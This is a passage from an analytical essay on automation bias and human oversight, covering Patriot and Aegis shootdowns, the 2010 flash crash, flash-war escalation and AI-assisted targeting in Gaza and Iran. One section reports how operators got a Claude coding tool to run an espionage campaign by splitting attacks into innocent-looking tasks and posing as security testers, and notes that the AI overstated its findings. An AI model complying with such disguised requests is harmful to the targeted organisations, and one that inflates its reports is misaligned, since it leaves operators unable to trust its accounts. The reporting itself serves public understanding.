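Fifteen years before the Patriot incidents, the crew of an American warship made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

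The official American investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gave the machine a smaller role. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, but sailors in the combat centre reported that it was descending towards them. The crew expected an attack and interpreted the data to match. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and the captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

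Keeping people in the decision is not enough to prevent a disaster, and neither is trusting the computer more. Trusting it might have saved Flight 655, but it contributed to the shooting down of the Tornado. The crews needed a way to tell, in the time they had, whether the computer was right.

In 2024 Lauren Kahn and two colleagues at the Georgetown research centre CSET compared Patriot with Aegis and attributed much of the difference to how the Army and the Navy used the systems, rather than to the technology. Patriot crews used the automatic settings by default. After 2003, the Army tried out a coordination centre for Patriot battalions that Hawley compares to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, where more people share a wider view of the situation. Such a centre does not guarantee that crews will avoid mistakes, since the *Vincennes* had one.

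### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents cannot show how often people follow bad advice, because nobody counts the times a crew catches an error. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question experimentally with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. After five practice rounds, each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from partly hidden features, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants gave an initial answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing, and the researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

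Horowitz and Kahn scored people's background in AI by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a middling background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

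The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. Participants' background in AI also explained very little of the variation in behaviour.

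In May 2025 the researchers, now with Laura Resnick Samotin, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those where the AI was right. The statistical model predicts that when the AI is wrong, cadets will follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

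The result is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent correct in practice compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, although the model adjusts for this. They also took the test three years later, when AI tools were far more common. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people ignore good advice more often than they accept bad advice. They say they counted only trials where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their total of 1,592 is close to the number of trials that would have had AI advice of any kind, which is about 1,560 for 702 people with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions. The cadets' total is also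 close to the number of all their AI trials. The counts therefore probably include many trials where the participant's first answer was right, the AI agreed and the participant kept it, which is not a rejection of advice.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Kahn and colleagues count this as well-calibrated trust, but chance determined whether the advice was right, regardless of the label. Officers who rely on such assurances will do well if the assurances are accurate. Patriot crews in 2003 had heard that their system was reliable, and it was less reliable than they believed.

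The experiments leave out much of what Hawley describes. Participants knew that a decision was coming every few seconds, had not spent a night watching an empty screen, and did not risk death if they waited. The experiments could not measure errors of omission, where a person misses a danger because the machine gives no alert. They also did not let participants get used to a system that is almost always right. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so the supervisors of a more accurate Patriot might need to be more alert.

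### What changed, and what supervision can do in seconds

The strictest change came during the war, after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot launched nothing more in that war. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. By luck, no more missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to approve launches in 2017.

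The Army also changed its software, added checks to the chain of decisions and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But when it tested new software in 2006, errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. Ten years later, he wrote that training was not much longer, that soldiers still left the crews before becoming fully proficient, and that similar errors still occurred when a test departed from its script.

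A rule that a person must approve every shot would probably have changed only one of the three shootdowns. The Patriot crew decided to fire at the Tornado, according to the British account, and the captain of the *Vincennes* ordered the shot at the airliner. The F/A-18 might have survived, because the tactical director would have learned from a separate request to approve the launch that the system was about to fire.

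The British inquiry's other findings point to precautions that people could have taken before or during the Tornado's flight, without relying on a Patriot crew to spot the error in the last minute. Controllers could have tested the aircraft's transponder after take-off, engineers could have given the cockpit a warning for every kind of IFF failure, and planners could have routed returning aircraft away from the batteries. Someone could also have narrowed the computer's criteria to the missiles Iraq had.

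Supervision can still work when there are only seconds to decide, if the supervisor has a specific check to make and the information to make it. For example, the screen might display a safe return corridor showing where friendly aircraft should be. Supervision works badly when the only task is to decide whether the computer seems right. Under heavy missile attack, even a good check may take too long, and Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation in that case. American policy also allows for supervised defences of this kind. But the Defense Science Board expected future Patriot crews to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time, when the automatic setting they need against the missiles could again put friendly pilots at risk.

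## The 2010 flash crash, AI-run cyber attacks and the idea of a flash war

The Patriot accidents began with a fault or error, such as a dead transponder or a false missile track. Automated systems can also cause harm when each works as its owner intended, because one system's actions can trigger another's.

### Two sellers and a $23 million book

In spring 2011 a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went on Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes watching the prices climb and working out the rules behind them. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

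Each rule makes some business sense. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a hair. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy it elsewhere if an order came in, so it needed a margin. But 0.9983 × 1.270589 is about 1.268, so every full round raised both prices by roughly 27 per cent. Applying the two rules to the first price gives:

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
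|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| 1 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| 2 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

The last figure is within two dollars of the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw on the page. At this rate a price doubles about every three rounds. Bordeebook's copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed by cutting its own to $134.97. Under the same rules, bordeebook's price would have taken 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, to return to its peak.

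Prices keep rising if the two factors multiply to more than 1, and keep falling if they multiply to less than 1. Neither seller could have found the problem by examining only its own rule, but a maximum price in either program would have stopped both prices from climbing. Speed had little to do with it, since the prices changed about once a day and people at either business could have stepped in at any time if they had been looking.

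### From 2:32 to 3:08 on 6 May 2010

A year earlier, programs on the American stock market had reacted to one another much faster. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC, which regulates futures, and the SEC, which regulates shares. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report's main narrative and add an analysis of every trade in the market where the trouble started.

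That market was for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Prices had been falling all day. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on shares it held. It used a program that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however long it took.

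At first there were enough buyers. Some were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from small price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold shares, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

Tying sales to volume usually keeps a big seller from disturbing the price. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts among themselves. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders and similar middlemen never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts. They therefore had to resell most of what they bought, and each resale added to the volume that set the program's pace. If the program met its 9 per cent target, about 390,000 contracts changed hands in those 13 minutes,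 roughly eleven for every one the fund sold.

By 2:45:28 buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning. Duffy (2010), who chaired the exchange's parent company, told the US Senate that the price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts. Those contracts were worth around $55 million, a small sum in this market, but they were enough to fill roughly all the remaining buy orders.

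At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its earlier level. Shares fared worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

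Researchers still disagree about how much blame the fund's program deserves. The market-data company Nanex argued that the program never sent orders that would trade immediately at the going price. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that about half of its orders were of that kind, but they also suspected a breakdown in the arbitrage that normally ties futures to shares. In 2015 American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel, in his case large sell orders. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three days before it. The official report drew on an early version of their work, so their findings don't independently support it.

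Unlike the fund's case, Sarao's suggests that an enemy can try to deceive a military's software, much as a trader can deceive other people's programs with orders he plans to cancel.

### What the five-second pause did

The CME's safeguard pauses trading when a chain of stop orders is about to push the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than 6 points in either direction. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trade goes through. The exchange then reopens with an auction that sets a single price, as it does at the start of each day. The five-second pause was long enough for buyers' orders to collect, but far too short to investigate anything.

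A machine stopped the market automatically, under rules people had set in advance. The crash is therefore weak evidence for the argument in Defense One (2015) that a person in the loop can act as a "human circuit breaker" for automated weapons. The fund's staff had 13 minutes to halt their program, but it still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when the pause began.

The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, as does the fact that many shares, which had no similar pause, kept falling after the futures began to recover. But it is hard to be sure from a single event. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require such pauses in every share market. In the *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, Bart Chilton, a member of the futures commission, called for "deep breath mechanisms".

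Regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading in a single share when its price moves too far too quickly, and tightened the rule for halting the whole market. The old rule required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index. According to early figures from CFTC and SEC (2010), the Dow fell by at most 9.16 per cent on the day of the crash, so the rule was not triggered. Under the current rule, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes. That index was down 8.58 per cent at its low during the crash, which would have triggered a halt.

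The CME's pauses have since become fairly routine. investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018) describes several ten-second pauses as trading opened one evening. During them, the exchange kept accepting orders with a specified price but rejected orders to trade immediately at any available price. A pause can therefore block the most dangerous actions and let others continue.

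### The argument for a flash war

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, use both the book and the crash to argue that autonomous weapons could start a war by accident. They imagine a severe crisis in which two states have drone swarms close to each other. Each swarm's software has a split second to react to signs of an attack, and it may have to strike back before the enemy destroys it. The software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a drone might malfunction and swerve. One side's software responds, the other's responds to that, and the crisis becomes a war before anyone has considered it. The two sides cannot rehearse this beforehand, because rivals do not test their weapons together.

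Scharre makes much the same argument in Foreign Policy (2018), including his point that battlefields have no circuit breakers. Altmann and Sauer add that a stock exchange has an authority above the traders to enforce common rules, while international politics has none. They attribute the 2010 circuit breakers to monitoring authorities on the New York Stock Exchange, but in the official account the pause was on the CME, a futures exchange in Chicago. This correction strengthens their point, because the CME could stop everyone at once only because every E-mini trade goes through its computer. Opposing armies have no shared system that could stop their missiles in the same way.

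Whether automated fighting grows into a flash war depends on how strongly each side's software responds to a strike. Suppose each side answers every strike with one 1.2 times as large. Each round of strike and reply then multiplies the violence by 1.44, and after ten rounds it is about 38 times its starting level. If each side instead answers with 0.8 times what it received, the violence falls to about 1 per cent of its starting level over ten rounds. Automation speeds up both processes.

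Restrained rules can still lead to escalation if the sensors are poor. If both sides intend to answer each strike with 0.9 times its force but overestimate every incoming strike by 30 per cent, each answers at 1.17 times, and the violence grows by 37 per cent a round. Secrecy makes such errors likely, since no army can observe its enemy as exactly as bordeebook's program could read profnath's price. Secrecy can also break the loop, because software will not respond to an action it does not detect.

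Altmann and Sauer accept that the flash-war mechanism would not work against an opponent without autonomous weapons. A small version of it, with a machine on one side and a person on the other, occurred in a 2003 friendly-fire incident, when an F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery that had wrongly tracked him. The incident escalated no further, partly because both belonged to the same coalition.

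Stock exchanges could also cancel the worst trades of 6 May, whereas a mistaken strike is much harder to reverse because it can kill people. A single exchange of fire between machines might start a war that people then continue at their own pace, out of anger or fear. Such a war would fit part of the flash-war forecast even if the machines stopped firing after one minute.

### How travel time changes the pace

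Orders travel almost instantly, but weapons take time to cross the distance between the two sides. In the table, two forces each fire when the other's weapon arrives, and one strike and one reply count as an exchange. The distances and speeds are illustrative.

| What crosses the gap | Ten exchanges, fully automatic | Ten exchanges, if people take 10 minutes over each strike |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise missiles, 1,000 km at 900 km/h | 22 hours | 26 hours |
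| Drones, 5 km at 100 km/h | 1 hour | 4 hours 20 minutes |
| Drones, 500 m at 100 km/h | 6 minutes | 3 hours 26 minutes |
| Network commands, 0.1 seconds | 2 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Altmann and Sauer are right to place their swarms close together, because at that range the pace of the fighting depends on how quickly decisions are made. When drones are 500 metres apart, the exchange lasts an afternoon with people involved, but without them it is over before a headquarters has understood the first report. The pace of the missile duel depends on the weapons instead, so removing people saves only about three hours in 26, and leaders have an hour between strikes to telephone each other.

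Distance protects people less if a force does not wait for the enemy's weapons to land. Software that fires as soon as it detects a launch could send missiles within seconds, and the enemy's software could respond just as quickly. Both sides might launch everything they had while the first missile was still more than an hour from its target. People could still use that hour to take shelter or explain the mistake, but they could save the targets only if the missiles could be recalled or made to self-destruct.

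### A spying campaign run largely by AI

Commands sent over a network arrive almost instantly, so cyber operations should be where machines can most easily outrun people. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company, which makes the Claude AI models, detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

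The operators chose the targets and built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks, each of which looked innocent on its own. They also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms testing defences. Copies of Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

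Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The company first announced that the attack had reached thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. The corrected rate is far slower, but still faster than any human hacker could type.

People still made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. They approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper, and the final choice of what to steal. In one example the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another the AI spent two to six hours on a database and the operator five to 20 minutes. If the shortest times are paired with each other, and the longest with each other, the operator's share was about 3 to 6 per cent.

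These operators were in the loop and could say no, but they had difficulty knowing whether the AI's reports were accurate. Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries. The attackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An operator who approved a break-in after two minutes reading the AI's own summary was in much the same position as an officer approving targets from a confidence score.

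Outside experts doubted parts of the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attack. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that the attackers got so much more out of the models than other users do. Anthropic based its figure of 80 to 90 per cent on the pace and pattern of requests, which show what Claude did but may miss work the operators did elsewhere. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, and its report recommends using such AI. The figure is best read as the company's estimate, though the corrected request rate and the approvals Anthropic described would be enough to show extensive automation even if the true share were lower.

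Although the campaign's individual actions were fast, the operation as a whole was slow. Some of Claude's work continued across several days, and Anthropic took ten days to map the operation while it banned accounts and warned the victims. Anthropic reported no automatic retaliation against the attackers, and without it there is no loop that could grow as the book prices did.

Automated defence does not escalate a cyber conflict, because a program that disconnects an infected computer makes the next round of attacks smaller. Automated retaliation could make the next round larger, but it would need to identify the attacker correctly within seconds and already have a way into the attacker's network. A skilled intruder can route an attack through someone else's computers. Retaliation would then hit a bystander and might bring a third state into the conflict.

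Anthropic could also ban the attackers' accounts because they were using its service, which gave it something close to an exchange's power to stop trading. If a state runs an AI model on its own computers, no outside company can cut off its access in this way.

### Brakes for military systems

The simplest safeguard is a limit on what a system may do before a person renews its permission. A maximum price would have ended the Amazon spiral, and a maximum number of launches could limit an automated exchange in the same way. A force can adopt such a limit without the enemy's agreement, and it can count its own launches much more reliably than it can judge what the enemy is doing. But there may be no limit that is low enough to prevent a disaster and still high enough for the force to survive a real attack.

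A time limit, after which a weapon returns or disarms itself, works only if it is short relative to the pace of the fighting. Drones 500 metres apart could complete 16 exchanges within a ten-minute limit. The weapon also needs a way to receive a renewal when the enemy is jamming its radio. The person who renews the limit has to know what the weapon has been doing, because the limit does little if renewal becomes a habit.

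Geographic limits can give people more time to react by keeping forces apart. To guarantee ten minutes between launch and impact, two sides would need to be about 17 kilometres apart if their weapons fly at 100 kilometres an hour, and 150 kilometres apart if they fly at 900. A weapon confined to an area must know where it is even when satellite navigation fails, and both sides must respect the distance for it to protect anyone. Such buffers are plausible in a tense peace but hardly along an active front.

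The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes automatic limits on military AI once a conflict's intensity passes a set threshold, which is closer to the market's solution. Such a system needs a reliable measure of intensity. Markets can use public prices, but a military would rely on the same sensors whose errors might have started the escalation. An enemy who knew the threshold could also trigger the limits deliberately and attack while they were in force. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a speed limit on warfare sounds appealing but that he does not know how to impose one in practice.

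A partial pause might reduce the danger. The CME did something similar in 2018, when it rejected some kinds of order and accepted others. Past the threshold, a ship could keep shooting down incoming missiles automatically but would need a person's approval to attack the launcher, so its automatic responses would no longer escalate the fighting. It would be harder to separate defence from attack in this way for Altmann and Sauer's swarms, whose best defence may be to destroy the other swarm first.

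Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the leading military powers to keep autonomous weapons, especially swarms, from interacting at all and to bar them from attacking targets such as nuclear weapons. They doubt that any state able to build such weapons would accept the loss of military capability. Inspectors would also face the same difficulty as with DARPA's converted F-16s, because a state could remove a software limit the day a war begins.

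## AI-assisted target lists in Gaza and Iran

A limit on how many weapons a machine may launch does not affect software that only proposes targets. Such software cannot start an automatic spiral, because a person must approve a strike before anything happens. The danger is that it can propose more targets than people have time to examine, and they may approve them anyway. Critics say this happened in Israel's war in Gaza from October 2023, and again in the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

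### From surveillance data to a target list

Armed forces collect more intercepted calls and messages, satellite images and drone video than any staff could review. In 2010 the US Air Force complained of "swimming in sensors and drowning in data", according to the academics Craig Jones and Helen Kinsella in CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*. Militaries keep the details of their systems secret, but the general method for turning this material into a list of targets is known.

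The software first groups records that seem to belong together, such as a phone number, a face in a video and an address that all point to one man. Analysts give it examples of people or buildings they consider military, and ideally of others they know to be civilian. The software finds features that the military examples share, such as frequent calls to known fighters, and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Someone chooses a cut-off, and everyone who scores above it goes on the list. Other software can add a location, an estimate of the number of civilians nearby and a suggested weapon. An officer then reviews each entry and approves or rejects it, and a pilot or drone crew may look at the target once more before firing.

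People can therefore check the examples, the cut-off, the individual entry and the scene of the attack. Debates about human control mostly concern the individual entry, but the cut-off can matter more. Suppose 10,000 fighters live among 490,000 civilians. A strict cut-off that catches 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians produces a list of 13,900 people, of whom 4,900 are civilians. A looser cut-off that catches 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the civilians produces a list of 24,200 people, of whom 14,700 are civilians. The civilian share rises from 35 to 61 per cent, although the software and data are the same. A commander who asks for more names therefore gets a less reliable list, and reviewers have both more entries to check and more mistakes to catch.

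### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's air force ran out of targets in Gaza in 2014. The military set up a target division in 2019 to solve this problem, but the air force ran out again in 2021. One of the division's main tools is the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that seem to belong to an armed group and recommends them to an analyst. The analyst decides whether to pass them on to forces in the field.

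Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that it used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the war of May 2021 the new system produced 100 a day, half of which the military attacked. If those figures are right, the rate rose 730-fold. A lecturer interviewed by NPR estimated that 20 officers might once have found 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel found 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is 50 to 120 times as fast. About 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in the 2021 war came from the Gospel, so people and other tools still found most of them.

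The pace rose after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. By mid-December the Israeli military said it was striking as many as 250 targets a day and had struck more than 22,000 in all. It is unclear how many of these targets the Gospel proposed. +972 Magazine, an Israeli news site, reported that the system generated targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer described it to the magazine as "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation.

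The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a research group that reviewed the 2021 war, found that the Gospel's data included confirmed targets but lacked examples of things that were not targets, because analysts had thrown those away. This left the program with little basis for recognising harmless buildings. The institute's vice president said he hoped the military had since fixed the problem.

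Most of what the public knows about Lavender, a system that lists people, comes from *'Lavender'*, an article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. It reports that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. The army adopted it widely after checking a sample of the list and finding about 90 per cent of the entries correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to use the lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone. In a passage quoted in Longreads (2024), one officer said that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male.

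If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The true number could be higher or lower, depending on how the army chose the sample and what it counted as a correct entry. Checking that a target is male would catch few of these errors. It would stop a strike on a woman the software had mistaken for a fighter, but not one on a male teacher whose calls resembled a fighter's.

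The officer described handling dozens of targets a day. Three dozen checks of 20 seconds take only 12 minutes, so the number of targets alone does not explain why the checks were so short. He may have had other duties, or may have had to act before the target moved. But he also said that he added nothing except a stamp of approval, which suggests that he saw no point in looking longer when his orders did not require it.

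A wrong entry could lead to the deaths of many people besides the one on the list. The Conversation describes another reported system, "Where's Daddy?", that monitored people marked by Lavender and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families. Abraham's sources said that the army typically attacked low-ranking militants with unguided bombs that destroyed the whole house. Jones and Kinsella write, citing Israeli intelligence sources, that the two listing systems allowed up to 100 civilian deaths, and occasionally more, for a strike on one suspected fighter. People set these limits, so more time to review each name would not lower them.

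### How strong the evidence from Gaza is

Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. He shared their testimony with the Guardian, which published its own account, so the two reports are not independent. The 20-second figure is one officer's description of his own habit, and others may have taken longer. But the officers described conduct that reflects badly on themselves, and at least one defended it. He said that nobody has time in war to vet every junior militant carefully, and that he was willing to accept the software's margin of error.

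The Israeli military called some of the claims baseless and said others reflected a misunderstanding of its directives and international law. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as only a database for cross-referencing intelligence about militants, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

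The army and the officers agree that a database of suspected militants helped people choose targets, but disagree about whether officers had to look beyond it in the autumn of 2023. Commanders under pressure for more targets could have let a written rule requiring an independent examination lapse, but the officers go further and say that the army approved the shortcut. The orders from those weeks and a log showing how long each approval took would largely settle the dispute.

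### Maven in the Iran campaign

Staff use the American system in Iran, the Maven Smart System, for a wider range of jobs, from choosing targets to commanding forces. The software, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven also takes in some data from large language models such as Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, fell out with the US government over limits on military use.

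Senior US officials said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, confirmed in a statement quoted by CNA that his forces used AI tools. He said the tools could cut work that took hours or even days to seconds, so that leaders could make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

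Officials who described the targeting process to Bloomberg gave a more specific and more modest figure. Bloomberg's investigation, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports that staff in earlier conflicts needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. This figure covers only the preparation of lists, not the time anyone spent judging a target.

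The investigation puts the first day's total at more than 1,000 targets, close to Bloomberg's earlier figure of 1,000. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel together claimed 4,000 in the first four days, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State. If both totals are right, the American pace must have fallen after the first day, since the two countries together averaged 1,000 a day. The totals come from the attackers and do not show how many of the targets Maven helped to select.

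CNA's commentary also says that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to cut a team from 2,000 people to 20. That misreads the Georgetown comparison with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison did not find that any one team had shrunk, and it was not about Centcom or the war with Iran.

### The school in Minab

On the first day, 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. American planners had targeted the two-storey building believing it belonged to the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Los Angeles Times gives the death toll as more than 150, including at least 123 children; the Arms Control Association gives it as over 170, and CNA as at least 175.

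The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a legitimate military target. Just Security, a website on national security law, writes that satellite images show the school being separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, with a fence, bright paint and playgrounds. Bloomberg found that the new walls and entrances were in place by 2017 and that a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the building had not always been a school, and it is unclear exactly when the school opened.

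At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them as early as 2019, but in a computer system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database that planners use for targeting, so the site's old label stayed in place. In February 2026 planners wanted a first strike that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on their list. The site was entered into Maven with its old label, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day.

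After that, staff missed several chances to catch the error. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays this account and adds that the sources believed the decision contributed directly to the strike. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that nobody from the units that work to reduce civilian harm reviewed the site, a step that was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

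### Old data, human error and AI

All the American accounts agree that old data played a part. The preliminary military inquiry, which the New York Times reported on 11 March, blamed the United States and suggested that outdated targeting data was the cause. It did not determine why staff had used the old data or who had failed to check it. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also described a probable intelligence error on the target list.

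The role of AI is less certain. Semafor's unnamed sources blamed people, not the software. Semafor also points out that reviewers with only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in them, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

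CNN's account, in which people ignored the software's warnings, is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's, in which people waited for warnings that never came. They could both be true if the alerts were in a different program from Maven, or if different staff were involved. The difference matters for any remedy, because adding alerts would help people who are waiting for them but wouldn't stop commanders from overriding them.

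None of these accounts shows that an AI system mistook the school for a naval building. The mistake began with a label that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not corrected. On the evidence so far, Maven contributed by moving that label quickly through the planning and by giving some staff the impression that a person or a system had already checked it. Patriot crews showed the same kind of automation bias in 2003, but they had only seconds to find a mistake. There was much more time to find this one, because the target was a fixed building and the analyst's note about the school was about seven years old.

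The rush came from the decision to hit so many targets at once. The need for surprise was a good reason to strike the base on the first day, before its crews could disperse, but a much weaker reason to include a building whose file was years out of date. Removing one doubtful site from a list of more than 1,000 would hardly have weakened the attack.

United Nations investigators gave a different account of the intelligence. They said the United States relied on inadequately verified information suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Planners may have had both the old label and a newer report about a commander, but it is unclear from the published accounts how the two were related.

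The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It said the United States knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, the legal duty most directly at issue. A senior US official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians, and the Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report.

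The Pentagon's own report might resolve some of these contradictions. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, intended to hold it until after the elections at the earliest, but had not settled on a date. The House's draft defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon could still delay, since it maintains that the investigation is ongoing.

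### How many people a real check would need

The number of reviewers a force needs depends on how many targets it has, how many people look at each one, how long each person takes and how much time is available:

people at work = targets × reviewers per target × hours per review ÷ hours available

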